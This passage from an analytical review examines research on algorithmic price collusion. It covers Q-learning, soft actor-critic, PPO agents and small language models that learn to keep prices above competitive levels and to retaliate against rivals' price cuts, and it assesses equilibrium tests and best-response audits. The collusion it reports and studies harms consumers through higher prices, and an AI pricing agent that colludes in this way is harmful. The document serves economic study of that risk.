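If so, the 50.5 per cent is an upper limit on the share of sessions in Nash equilibrium, because a session can pass the check even when a longer deviation would be profitable. At δ = 0.95, an improvement an agent can repeat every period is also worth 20 times as much as the same improvement made once. By the one-shot deviation principle, a Q-loss of zero in all 225 states would rule out profitable longer deviations too, but hardly any session met that condition.

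### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues also checked how the rival reacts to a deviation. They let the two frozen policies settle, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned policies again. In the main version, the forced price was the one that maximized that period's profit against the rival's current price. The change in the deviating algorithm's discounted profit is a one-period gain.

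The rival usually responded by cutting its own price. When both algorithms had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period, to roughly 1.54. The deviating algorithm also chose a low price, on average slightly above its rival's. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the deviating algorithm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average. At a shared price of 1.78, the best cut raises profit by about 10 per cent in that period. One period accounts for 5 per cent of the discounted total when δ is 0.95, so the cut adds about 0.5 per cent to the total. For the net loss to be 3 to 4 per cent, the lower prices that followed must have cost the algorithm seven to nine times as much as the cut earned. These lower prices were still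 a much milder punishment than grim trigger would impose.

Calvano and colleagues repeated the test for every possible price cut, with similar results. More than 95 per cent of cuts were unprofitable, even though half the sessions failed the equilibrium check. Both results can hold because a session fails if either algorithm has even one better price, higher or lower, in any state on its path, whereas the price-cut test counts each cut separately. Calvano and colleagues also tried forced cuts lasting five periods and report that prices followed a similar pattern. However, a fixed five-period cut is only one of many longer deviations and may not be the most profitable.

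They interpret the reaction as a learned punishment. Their best evidence is that after small price cuts, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. A system that was simply drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. The severity of the rival's response also correlated strongly with profits across different learning and exploration settings (coefficient 0.76).

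### The objection: the same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that a price pattern of this kind doesn't show that the policies are in equilibrium. They reduce the market to two prices, the competitive 1.473 and the monopoly 1.925. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180.

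Their counterexample is a pair of policies that both charge the low price only after a period in which firm 1 alone charged it. If a tester forces firm 1 to cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Firm 1 gains 0.0304 at first and loses 0.95 × 0.1146 = 0.109 afterwards, so the cut lowers its total profit. Calvano and colleagues observed this pattern, but the policies are not in equilibrium, because firm 2 could undercut in every period without any reaction and raise its discounted profit from 6.75 to 7.36, or by 9 per cent.

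This example is only a limited objection to the test, because forcing firm 2 to make the cut would expose the flaw. Firm 2 would gain 0.0304 and suffer no punishment. Calvano and colleagues describe forcing one algorithm in each session, so they could have missed such a flaw in some sessions. But the two algorithms start out identical, so a tester who picks one arbitrarily would pick the unpunished one about half the time. If fewer than 5 per cent of cuts were profitable, lopsided pairs like this one can hardly have made up more than a tenth of the sessions.

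The earlier pair of grim trigger and tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6 is a better counterexample. It passes the one-period test on path whichever agent defects, but it isn't an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues are therefore right that an unprofitable one-period cut doesn't establish an equilibrium, although their own example shows only that a tester must examine both agents.

The size of firm 2's loss also depends heavily on how the Q-loss is defined. Firm 2 loses 0.0304 out of 6.75, or 0.45 per cent, if the Q-loss counts only a single price change, but 9 per cent if it counts a switch to the best policy. A tester who found a loss of 0.45 per cent might dismiss it as a rounding error caused by the price grid.

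### Checking every pair of strategies

With two prices there are only four states, so each firm has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs. At δ = 0.95 and without random prices, they found three equilibria, in each of which both firms use the same strategy: always charging the low price, grim trigger, or win-stay-lose-shift. They count the last two as collusive because both charge the high price after mutual cooperation and the low price after a rival's cut. Win-stay-lose-shift was not an equilibrium in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but here it is one whenever δ exceeds 0.27, because the gain from undercutting is so small.

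The random prices during training affect which of these equilibria the algorithms can learn. While a rival still chooses many prices at random, it doesn't punish reliably, and always charging the low price is the only equilibrium. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium once the probability of a random price falls below 52 per cent, and win-stay-lose-shift once it falls below 29 per cent. In den Boer and colleagues' simulations, pairs of algorithms began to settle on each strategy at about the time the probability fell below that strategy's threshold.

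They ran 1,000 simulations, which ended as follows.

| Final pair of strategies | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both win-stay-lose-shift | 41% |
| Both grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always charge the low price | 3.6% |
| Not an equilibrium | about 53% |

By the end, both firms were charging the high price in about 75 per cent of periods. The two collusive equilibria occurred in 43.4 per cent of simulations, so they account for at most 43.4 of those 75 percentage points. The rest, at least 42 per cent of the high-price outcomes, must have come from strategy pairs that were not collusive equilibria.

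However, den Boer and colleagues require a best response in all four states. This is subgame perfection, a stricter standard than the on-path check behind Calvano and colleagues' 50.5 per cent. The last row of the table would therefore include two tit-for-tat players who have settled at the high price, even though they are in Nash equilibrium.

The same is true of many other pairs. If a firm's rival answers every cut with the low price, the firm earns an extra 0.0304 from the cut and loses at least 0.109 in the next period. Undercutting again repeats the loss. Two policies are therefore best responses to each other on path if both keep to the high price once both have charged it and answer a cut with the low price. Sixteen of the 256 pairs meet these conditions, but only two are equilibria in every state. Den Boer and colleagues don't report how often the other fourteen appeared, so the share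 of high-price outcomes without a Nash equilibrium may be well below 42 per cent.

The two-price shares also can't be assumed to hold in the original market. With 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can list all the equilibria by checking every pair. But testing a single pair only requires solving one decision problem with 225 states for each firm.

### Deviating to another algorithm

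Den Boer and colleagues also argue that testing the final policies is the wrong way for a firm to decide which software to use. With δ = 0.95, profit earned after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1 per cent of total discounted profit, but the algorithms need at least 400,000 periods to settle. A firm that discounts at this rate would gain almost nothing from the collusion it eventually reached.

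They therefore compare whole algorithms, including the profits made during learning. Their alternative is Exp3, a standard method that keeps a score for each price and chooses high-scoring prices more often, without reacting to the rival's last price. At δ = 0.9999, on the same scale from competitive to monopoly profit, two Q-learners earn 0.49 each. If one firm switches to Exp3, it earns 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner earns 0.26. If both switch, each earns 0.37. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, with a deviation gain of 0.13 for a firm that abandons Q-learning while its rival keeps it. At δ = 0.95 the choice makes almost no difference, because both algorithms are still choosing prices nearly at random during the periods that carry most of the weight in discounted profit.

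This gain concerns the choice of a learning method, so it can be positive even if the final policies are exact best responses to each other. It is relevant to whether firms would adopt Q-learning. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) makes this argument central. It concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and that two firms running the same algorithm with identical settings from the same moment would suggest an explicit cartel agreement.

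### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguish two reasons for high prices. Collusion is genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the prices, and spurious if the algorithms keep prices high only because they miss opportunities to earn more. The distinction bears on den Boer and colleagues' objection, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues don't discuss that work. They are replying to John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, who had found high prices among algorithms that could not collude. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) had made the same reply in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, more than a year before den Boer and colleagues' paper appeared.

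Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used algorithms that either had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, or gave no weight to future profit, and so could not be deterred by later losses. Competitive pricing is the only equilibrium in both cases, but the algorithms settled on higher prices. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms explored. The algorithms started with profit estimates far above anything they could earn. Whenever an algorithm tried a price, it earned less than it had estimated, lowered its estimate for that price, and moved on to another. Once the estimates had fallen to realistic levels, this automatic search ended, and the algorithm could be left with a price that was not its best.

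To test this explanation, Calvano and colleagues compared these inflated starting values with random exploration in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Without memory, algorithms that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with inflated starting values settled much higher. The results were similar with a one-period memory and δ close to zero. As δ rose, the random explorers' prices rose too, until they earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit. Forced price cuts led to punishment in these patient pairs, but not in the pairs with inflated starting values that lacked memory or had δ close to zero.

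The 2020 experiments had shown the same dependence on patience. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold, profits fell from about 0.85 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit. As much as 0.12 of the remaining 0.16 could be due to rounding, because the exact competitive price is not on the grid.

This is good evidence that the random explorers' high prices depend on being able to react to a rival and on valuing future profits. We would expect an algorithm that had just failed to learn the benefits of undercutting to overprice without memory too. But the comparison doesn't show that the policies learned at δ = 0.95 are best responses. Den Boer and colleagues tested algorithms that also explored at random, remembered the last period and used δ = 0.95, and about half of the resulting pairs failed their strict equilibrium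 test. The 2023 paper cites the 2020 results, and hence the Q-loss, for its claim that random explorers stay close to optimal behaviour.

Both labels can apply to the same pair of algorithms. A rival's reaction may make every one-period price cut unprofitable, which looks like genuine collusion, even though a longer deviation the algorithms never tried would raise profits, which the paper describes as spurious collusion.

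## The same pricing agents tested with exact best responses

Calvano and colleagues concluded from the Q-loss that even a clever opponent could gain little by exploiting their trained algorithms, but the Q-loss may count only one-period price changes. A tester can calculate the gain from longer deviations exactly, because a frozen policy in this market is a table of 225 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did so for 1,024 pairs of algorithms they trained in a copy of the market. One-period price cuts again usually lost money, but the best deviation raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

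Demand, costs, the 15 prices and the discount factor of 0.95 were the same as in the original study. Each pair trained for 2 million periods, restarting from random prices every 10,000 periods. The auditors then switched off learning and random pricing. The pairs charged about 1.775 on average, or 0.668 on what the auditors call the collusion index, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. The original study's figure of 0.85 measures profits rather than prices. Two firms that both charge 1.775 earn 0.322 each, which is 0.87 on the profit scale, so the new algorithms were about as successful as the old ones.

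### A decision problem with 225 states

The test measures how much agent 1 could gain against agent 2's frozen policy. Let (a, b) be the state in which agent 1 last charged a and agent 2 last charged b, and let f(a, b) be the price agent 2 charges next. If agent 1 now charges p, it earns profit π(p, f(a, b)) and the next state is (p, f(a, b)). Agent 2 no longer learns and nothing is random, so agent 1 faces a single-agent problem with 225 states and 15 possible prices in each.

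The number of possible policies for agent 1 has 265 digits, so nobody can try them all. Dynamic programming finds the best policy without trying each one. One standard version, policy iteration, works as follows.

1. Compute the long-run profit V that agent 1's learned policy earns from every state. Each state's value is the current profit plus 0.95 times the value of the next state, which gives 225 linear equations with 225 unknowns.
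2. In every state, work out π(p, f(a, b)) + 0.95 × V(p, f(a, b)) for all 15 prices, and change the policy wherever another price gives a higher total.
3. Compute the values of the changed policy and return to step 2. Stop when no state has a better price.

Each round of changes raises the value of at least one state and lowers none. There are finitely many policies, so the procedure must end, usually after a few rounds. At that point no single price change helps in any state, so by the one-shot deviation principle the policy is a best response. The full-policy gain is the value of this policy at the prices where the pair had settled, minus the value of the learned policy at the same prices.

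In the first round, step 2 compares one-period gains, which are the gains to agent 1 from changing its price once and then returning to its learned policy. These may all be negative on path even though the full-policy gain is large. The first round can still improve agent 1's prices in off-path states, which makes those states more valuable to reach. A price cut that leads to one of them may then be profitable in the second round.

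### The one-period cut and the best response

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original forced price cut. The partner lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. On average, the deviating agent gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, and in the other 78 the partner reacted too mildly to offset the first-period gain.

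They then computed a best response for each of the 2,048 agents.

| Deviation | How often it paid | Average change in discounted profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the price for one period | 78 of 1,024 pairs | −0.173, or about −2.7% |
| Switch to a best response | 1,924 of 2,048 agents | +17.5%, or roughly +1.1 |

The table's conversions between percentages and amounts assume a discounted profit of about 6.4, which an agent earns when both firms charge 1.775. The 2.7 per cent loss is close to the 3 to 4 per cent loss in the original study.

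The median full-policy gain was 16.2 per cent and the largest was 93.7 per cent. Only 124 agents were already playing a best response. Both agents were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs, which makes that pair the only Nash equilibrium. The auditors describe the average gain as a sixth of the achievable payoff, which is slightly too high. The average gain is 17.5 per cent of what agents earn now, but at most 15 per cent of what they could earn.

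The gain is surprisingly large for a market in which partners retaliate. If the partner never reacted, the agent could repeat the price cut in every period and earn an extra 0.035 each time, for a discounted total of 0.035/0.05 = 0.70, or about 11 per cent of its profit. The average best response gained more than that. This comparison is rough, since an average of percentages gives extra weight to agents with low profits, but it suggests that the partners' learned reactions gave them little protection against an agent that knew those reactions in advance.

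Such an agent can look for a state where its partner keeps its price high despite being undercut, or for a sequence of prices that leads the partner to charge more than usual. Such opportunities are likely because the algorithms seldom visited most states during training. The auditors describe the learned off-path prices as "salt-and-pepper", with no visible pattern.

### The conflict with the original figures

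The 2020 study and the audit agree closely on the forced price cut, but they seem to contradict each other about best responses.

| | 2020 study | 2026 audit | Audit with the original stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 1,000 | 1,024 | 5 |
| Forced cut unprofitable | 93.6% | 92% | 5 of 5 pairs |
| Reported gain from a better reply | 0.2% (Q-loss) | 17.5% | 10.4% |
| Pairs in Nash equilibrium | 50.5% | 0.1% | not reported |

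Calvano and colleagues report the 93.6 per cent figure in their online appendix, for the same price cut that the auditors used. Their article gives the figure as more than 95 per cent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reconcile the figures by interpreting the Q-loss as a one-period gain, which is the comparison made in the first round of policy iteration.

Most of what Calvano and colleagues wrote points the other way. Their online appendix defines the Q-loss as the percentage difference between the payoff from a best response to the rival's final strategy and the payoff the algorithm gets, which is the full-policy gain. Earlier versions of the study support the same reading. In the January 2019 discussion paper *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put the potential gain from "a true best response" at 1 per cent on average among algorithms that weren't already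 playing one. In a December 2019 draft with the same title, they concluded that nobody could exploit the trained algorithms, "no matter how smart the opponent is". In the published article, they say only that there is very little scope for doing so.

The auditors' reading rests on the system of linear equations in the published article. Calvano and colleagues describe solving it and then picking the best prices, which amounts to doing steps 1 and 2 of policy iteration once. To find a best response, they would have had to repeat the steps, and the article mentions no repetition. So the texts define the Q-loss as a full-policy gain but describe a calculation that yields a one-step gain. Calvano and colleagues may have repeated the steps without saying so, since every round involves solving linear equations.

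Differences in training could also have produced the conflict. The auditors stopped every pair after 2 million periods instead of waiting until its policies stopped changing. Some pairs may not have settled by then, although the original sessions needed only a little over 1.5 million periods on average. The restarts from random prices also changed which states the algorithms experienced.

To check this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without restarts and with the original stopping rule. The average full-policy gain fell to 10.4 per cent. Training may therefore explain part of the 17.5 per cent, although five pairs are too few to measure how much. Training doesn't explain the whole conflict, because the Q-loss on path in the 2020 study had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across sessions, and five such sessions would practically never average 10.4 per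 cent.

The choice of states doesn't explain it either. The auditors measured the gain starting from the prices each pair had settled on, so their figure is also on-path. Even averaged over all 225 states, the original Q-loss was only 1.8 per cent.

On the one-step reading, however, the numbers are consistent. Since the average over all states is 1.8 per cent, there is at least one state where the agent could gain at least that much by changing its price once. The upper limit from the prisoner's dilemma, g/(1 − δ), is 20 times the largest one-step gain when δ is 0.95, so these figures allow a full-policy gain of 36 per cent or more. The sessions that Calvano and colleagues counted as Nash equilibria also had an average loss of 1.8 per cent over all states. An algorithm could therefore pass the on-path check without having learned good replies in other states, and longer deviations go through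 those states.

The most likely explanation is that the 2020 study defined one quantity and calculated another. If so, the share of sessions in Nash equilibrium may be far below 50.5 per cent, and the claim that a clever opponent could gain little would not follow from the Q-loss.

Anyone can check this, because the original simulation programs are in a public archive, *Data and Code for "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion"* (2020). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have also published their code and learned tables. The simplest test of their reading would be the one-step loss for their own 1,024 pairs, which they don't report. If they are right, that loss should be close to 0.2 per cent on path, at least in pairs trained under the original stopping rule.

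### Price increases and random policies

The auditors also questioned whether the partner's reaction is a punishment. They forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period, which benefits its partner. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the partner responded by cutting its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, before both prices returned to their earlier level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Epivent and Lambin had already found, in the same market, that price increases set off price wars just as cuts do. When Epivent and Lambin moved the available prices below the competitive level, the algorithms punished even increases towards that level.

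The partner reacted similarly to price cuts and increases, but slightly more strongly to cuts. After a cut, it lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, slightly more often than after an increase, and by an average of 0.30, compared with 0.27 after an increase. In their online appendix, Calvano and colleagues also describe the punishment as harshest after large cuts and milder after increases.

The next test concerned the return to high prices after a disturbance. Two frozen policies determine the next pair of prices from the last one, so from any starting point the prices must eventually settle into a constant pair or a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies, all 225 starting points led to the same constant pair or cycle. Prices under these policies would return to it after any disturbance, whether or not the disturbance was a deviation worth punishing. In the original study, prices similarly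 returned from every starting point in 92 per cent of sessions, but Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the algorithms had learned to resume cooperation.

For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled pairs of tables with random numbers and applied the same forced price cut. Prices returned exactly to their earlier level in 70.4 per cent of trials with random pairs, against 99.2 per cent with trained pairs. The return took 14.1 periods on average with random pairs and 5.1 with trained ones. A return to earlier prices is therefore weak evidence of a learned scheme, because random pairs produce it most of the time, although training does make it faster and more reliable.

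None of this rules out genuine deterrence. Suppose two agents each charge 1.78 if both charged 1.78 or both charged 1.47 in the last period, and otherwise charge 1.47. From any starting point they reach 1.78 within two periods, and they react to a price increase exactly as they react to a cut. Yet they are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so neither can gain by deviating. The best cut earns an extra 0.031 but lowers profit by 0.102 in the next period, when both charge 1.47, and that loss is 0.95 × 0.102 = 0.097 after discounting. Deviating during that period lowers the agent's profit immediately and prolongs the punishment.

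The auditors accept that a trigger rule may react to price increases as well as cuts, but their pivotal test is whether prices return to a single resting point. This example passes that test after every disturbance, as their trained pairs do. Unlike theirs, its full-policy gain is zero.

### Rematching the agents

Calvano and colleagues had already paired trained algorithms from different sessions and let them keep learning, but without random exploration of prices. Profits fell from 85 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to about 20 per cent. They then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not fully. Calvano and colleagues report in the appendix that profits reached 84 per cent with random exploration switched on again.

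This experiment mixes the effect of the strategy an algorithm has already learned with the effect of what it learns after meeting a new partner. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) separated the two by switching learning off. They used 20 prices instead of 15 and trained algorithms at several cost levels. When paired with new partners from otherwise identical training runs, the frozen policies earned roughly competitive profits on average, and further play did not restore their earlier high profits. When the algorithms could learn again, profits recovered to a relatively high level, but only after many more periods.

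Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen version on the policies they had audited. Over 2,000 random matchings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a drop of 80 per cent. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price. If each of those pairs had settled on a single price for both firms, a mixed pair that started at this price would stay there, because both policies prescribe it. But they averaged the index over all 225 starting points, and from most of these the mixed pairs evidently did not return to that price.

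Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting because the algorithms had adapted to one particular rival and could not coordinate with another. This is different from having a profitable deviation. Suppose one pair follows the rule above at 1.78 and another at 1.85. Both pairs are in equilibrium, but if they exchange partners, each agent treats the other's high price as a deviation and the new pairs charge 1.47 every second period. A deviation gain is measured against a fixed opponent, so a collapse after rematching does not show that the original policies were poor replies to each other.

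Conversely, high prices can be robust to new partners without being in equilibrium. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that prices survived a change of partner when each algorithm could observe only its own last price. In some markets, mostly those with higher costs, these prices were well above the competitive level. But an algorithm that can't see its rival's price can't react to a cut, so the rival's best response is to maximise current profit in every period. High prices of this kind therefore leave a profitable deviation.

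### Deterrence without an equilibrium

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that none of their tests shows a punishment mechanism, which they define strictly as a rule that keeps prices on a given path by making departures unprofitable. By that definition, the full-policy gain is enough to support their conclusion for almost every pair, because at least one agent could profit by departing.

Retaliation makes many price cuts unprofitable, but an agent that plans around it can still gain by deviating. The one-period cut would earn 0.035 if the partner did not react, but it loses 0.173 because the partner does. The auditors acknowledge that retaliation deters this simple deviation and describe the deterrence as incomplete, which is more accurate than claiming that no mechanism exists.

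The auditors' remaining tests are less informative. In one, they paired each agent with a grim-trigger opponent and started both at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of agents had undercut that price and set off a permanent price war. The auditors take this as evidence that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But the agents had trained with a partner that resumed high prices after a few periods, not one that punished forever. The test shows that the agents don't recognise an unfamiliar kind of punishment, but it is weak evidence about how they and their own partners deter each other.

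The auditors also compared each agent's reactions with the prices that would maximise its profit in the current period, and found only a weak relationship (an average rank correlation of 0.18). But punishing a rival or returning to cooperation often means giving up current profit, so even an ideal collusive policy could score poorly on this test. The auditors were also able to write working punishment rules, including grim trigger, into tables of the same size, so the algorithms' small memory does not explain why they failed to learn a complete scheme.

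The auditors suggest that prices stay high because the algorithms never try the profitable deviations, a situation game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. The full-policy gain is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it, because it measures the final policies and not how training produced them.

They also point out that their test is demanding, because computing an exact best response requires the partner's complete price table, which a real firm would not normally have, and a partner that has stopped learning. The 17.5 per cent is the most an agent could gain against a fixed partner, not a forecast of what a competitor would earn in a live market. For the same reason, they limit their policy conclusion to frozen algorithms. A new competitor would disrupt the high prices, but algorithms that keep learning could rebuild them.

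The results cover one demand formula, one grid of 15 prices and one discount factor, and they include only five pairs trained under the original stopping rule. They apply only to algorithms that store their estimates in a table. The forced price changes and the rematching would work equally well on neural networks, but the argument that prices must eventually repeat would not apply, because it relies on a finite list of states.

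## Neural-network agents in pricing and trade execution

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate exact best responses because each Q-learning agent had only 225 situations to react to. With continuous prices, there are infinitely many situations, and a neural network replaces the table that stored the agent's policy. The network is a formula with up to a million adjustable numbers that computes the next price from the last prices. Researchers cannot check its response to every situation, so they choose particular deviations, simulate them and record whether they are profitable. If none of these is profitable, another deviation still might be.

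### Soft actor-critic agents in the same market

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) examines whether modern algorithms learn to collude faster than Q-learning. Q-learning agents need about a million periods, or more than a century if firms change prices every hour. Frick kept Calvano and colleagues' duopoly but let the agents choose any price between about 1.43 and 1.97. He trained them with soft actor-critic, a widely used method for continuous actions.

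Each agent has two networks. The critic estimates how valuable each price is, given both firms' last prices. The actor gives the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the agent draws its next price. Q-learning changes one table entry at a time, whereas updating a network also shifts the estimates for nearby prices. The agents maximise average profit per period, without discounting future profit.

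Frick trained 100 pairs of agents from different random seeds. After 50,000 periods, or nearly six years if prices are set hourly, their profits were between 10 and 60 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, with a mean of about 30 per cent. The original Q-learning agents had reached 85 per cent.

### The forced price cut

To test a pair, Frick took these steps:

1. Freeze both networks and let each agent charge the mean of its distribution, so that nothing is random.
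2. Start from the average of the last 50 prices and let play settle for 50 periods.
3. Force one agent to charge the price that maximises its current profit against the rival's last price. This price is the static best response.
4. Let both agents follow their learned policies again.
5. Compare the deviating agent's profit with its profit in an undisturbed copy of the market over 100 periods, including the period of the cut.

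The result is a one-period gain. Frick tested each agent in each pair at five points during training.

| Training periods | Median gain | Mean gain | Unprofitable deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0012% | 0.1% | 41% | 35–49% |
| 20,000 | 0.0042% | 0.11% | 32% | 26–39% |
| 30,000 | 0.0071% | 0.22% | 29% | 23–36% |
| 40,000 | 0.0059% | 0.085% | 31% | 24–38% |
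| 50,000 | 0.0029% | 0.06% | 36% | 30–43% |

The highest share of unprofitable deviations comes at 10,000 periods, when the agents were hardly colluding and prices were still close to the competitive level. Near that level, each firm already charges nearly the best price against its rival, so a forced static best response changes almost nothing. If both firms charge 1.50, the best cut raises a firm's profit by only 0.1 per cent in that period, and even a slight reaction from the rival can wipe that out. At the exact competitive price the gain is zero, which Frick counts as unprofitable. An unprofitable deviation is therefore evidence of collusion only if prices are also well above the competitive level.

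Frick attributes the later rise from 29 to 36 per cent to agents learning to punish. The confidence intervals overlap, so the rise may be partly due to chance. The intervals may also be too narrow, because Frick resampled the tests individually, even though the two agents in each pair learned together.

High prices can also appear without punishment. When Frick used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common training method, profits rose more than 80 per cent of the way to the monopoly level in about 5,000 periods. But the PPO agents charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a rival could have undercut them and they would not have reacted.

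### How the horizon shrinks a gain

Even with discounting, the profitable deviations in Frick's tests typically gained hundredths of a per cent, and at most about 1 per cent. These figures depend heavily on how many periods the tester averages over, so their small size alone doesn't show that the strategies are close to equilibrium.

Frick gives the example of an agent that gains 20 per cent in one period, is not punished and then returns to its old price. The table also includes the gain from the most profitable price cut when both firms charge 1.56, a price at which each earns about the average profit Frick's agents reached. Cutting the price to 1.51 raises a firm's profit by 0.95 per cent in the period of the cut.

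| How the tester reports the gain | 20% gain in one period | Best cut from 1.56 |
|---|---|---|
| That period alone | 20% | 0.95% |
| Average over 2 periods | 10% | 0.47% |
| Average over 100 periods | 0.2% | 0.0095% |
| Average over 1,000 periods | 0.02% | 0.00095% |
| All future periods, δ = 0.95 | 1% | 0.047% |

An unpunished cut from a typical price would thus appear in Frick's results as a gain of about 0.01 per cent, which is between the median at 50,000 periods and the upper quartile of 0.017 per cent. The small gains therefore don't show that the agents had nearly reached equilibrium. We would expect gains of about this size even if rivals ignored the cut, because prices were only moderately high and Frick spread one period's gain over 100 periods. An agent that repeated the cut every period without a reaction from rivals would gain the full 0.95 per cent.

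A few outliers make the mean gains larger than this. In those cases the two firms may have been charging very different prices, or the price cut may have moved later prices in the deviating agent's favour.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, add up the discounted gain over five to nine periods instead of averaging it, and express the total as a share of one period's competitive profit. On that scale, an unpunished 20 per cent gain remains about 20 per cent, a hundred times Frick's figure for the same event.

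Discounting can change the sign of the deviation gain. Suppose a price cut earns 1.00 immediately and loses 1.02 in the next period. Without discounting the agent loses 0.02, but with δ = 0.95 it gains 1.00 − 0.969 = 0.031. The shares in Frick's table come from undiscounted averages, which count later punishment in full. With δ = 0.95, as in the original Q-learning study, the share of unprofitable deviations would probably be lower than 36 per cent. Under that stricter test, deviations by the Q-learning agents were unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

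For agents that learn to maximise average profit over an unlimited horizon, a single price cut does not change the objective if prices later return to their previous level. The gain from one period and the losses from a temporary punishment both shrink to zero when averaged over ever more periods. Only a deviation that continues, or that moves prices permanently, changes the average. The one-period test therefore suits these agents poorly, and a test of whole policies would suit them much better.

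### Are the agents playing mutual best responses?

Frick concludes that punishment makes one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases, "so that high prices are mutual best responses", but this doesn't follow from the test.

The 36 per cent is a share of individual agents, but best responses are mutual only if both agents in a pair pass. If passing were independent within pairs, both agents would pass in about 13 per cent of pairs. Frick does not report the true share, which could be anywhere from 0 to 36 per cent.

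Passing the test also does not make an agent's policy a best response. When Frick made agents repeat the forced price for five periods, 83 per cent of the previously unprofitable deviations remained unprofitable, so about 30 per cent of all agents passed both tests. Frick also tried a range of other prices for one period and found that, on average, none did better than the static best response. Because this result is an average, individual agents might still gain from a different price, including a higher one.

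Deviations to higher prices matter here because the agents settled far below the monopoly price. Frick describes the learned reactions as similar to tit-for-tat. Suppose two agents both start at 1.56 and always copy the other's last price. If one cuts its price to 1.51, it gains 0.0024 in that period but loses 0.024 in the next, when it returns to 1.56 and its rival charges 1.51. The pair therefore easily passes the forced-cut test. But either agent could raise its price to the monopoly level of 1.925 and keep it there. It would lose 0.105 in the first period, but its rival would then copy the increase, and both would earn 0.3375 per period instead of 0.258. At δ = 0.95, the full-policy gain is at least 27 per cent.

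Frick's agents did not copy exactly, so this doesn't measure their gains. It does show, as the exact audit of the Q-learning agents did, how much the forced cut can miss.

Whether a price cut is profitable also depends on its size. Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices against a rival that cheated, and the models learned to match price cuts. When copies of these models played each other, a copy gained by cutting its price by up to 5 per cent but lost by cutting it by 20 per cent. Testing only the 20 per cent cut would have missed the smaller, profitable ones.

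Frick also finds that in every run that passed, prices fell after the deviation and then recovered, and calls this a reward-punishment scheme. However, a falling price is weak evidence of punishment. According to Tran and Yu, a firm in this market that only maximises its current profit also responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price, by 29 to 44 per cent of the rival's cut. They therefore count a reaction as enforcement only if it is larger than that and makes the rival's cut unprofitable.

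A much stronger test was feasible because Frick's agents remember only two prices. A tester could divide the price range into a fine grid, calculate the rival's reaction at every point and find a nearly optimal reply by dynamic programming. Running that reply against the original network would give a lower bound on the full-policy gain. With longer memories, the grid quickly becomes too large, and a tester would have to train an exploiter instead.

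### Separating temptation from punishment in a trading game

A forced deviation gives one number that combines the agent's gain from deviating with its loss from the other agent's reaction. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) separates the two in a game about selling shares.

Two traders each have 100 units of the same asset and ten periods to sell them. Every sale lowers the price, partly for that period only and partly permanently. Each trader's cost is the value of its holdings at the starting price of 10 minus what it receives for them.

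If both traders sell 10 units in every period, each incurs a cost of 13 on holdings worth 1,000. This even schedule is the cooperative benchmark. But each trader would like to sell before the other has pushed the price down. A trader that moves one unit from the last period to the first lowers its own cost by 0.087 and raises the other's by 0.09. As in the prisoner's dilemma, if both rush to sell, they end up worse off than under the even schedule.

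Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of PPO agents, each for 40,000 rounds of the game. Each agent saw the price history and its own trades within the round, but not the other agent's trades. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium, but higher costs than with even selling.

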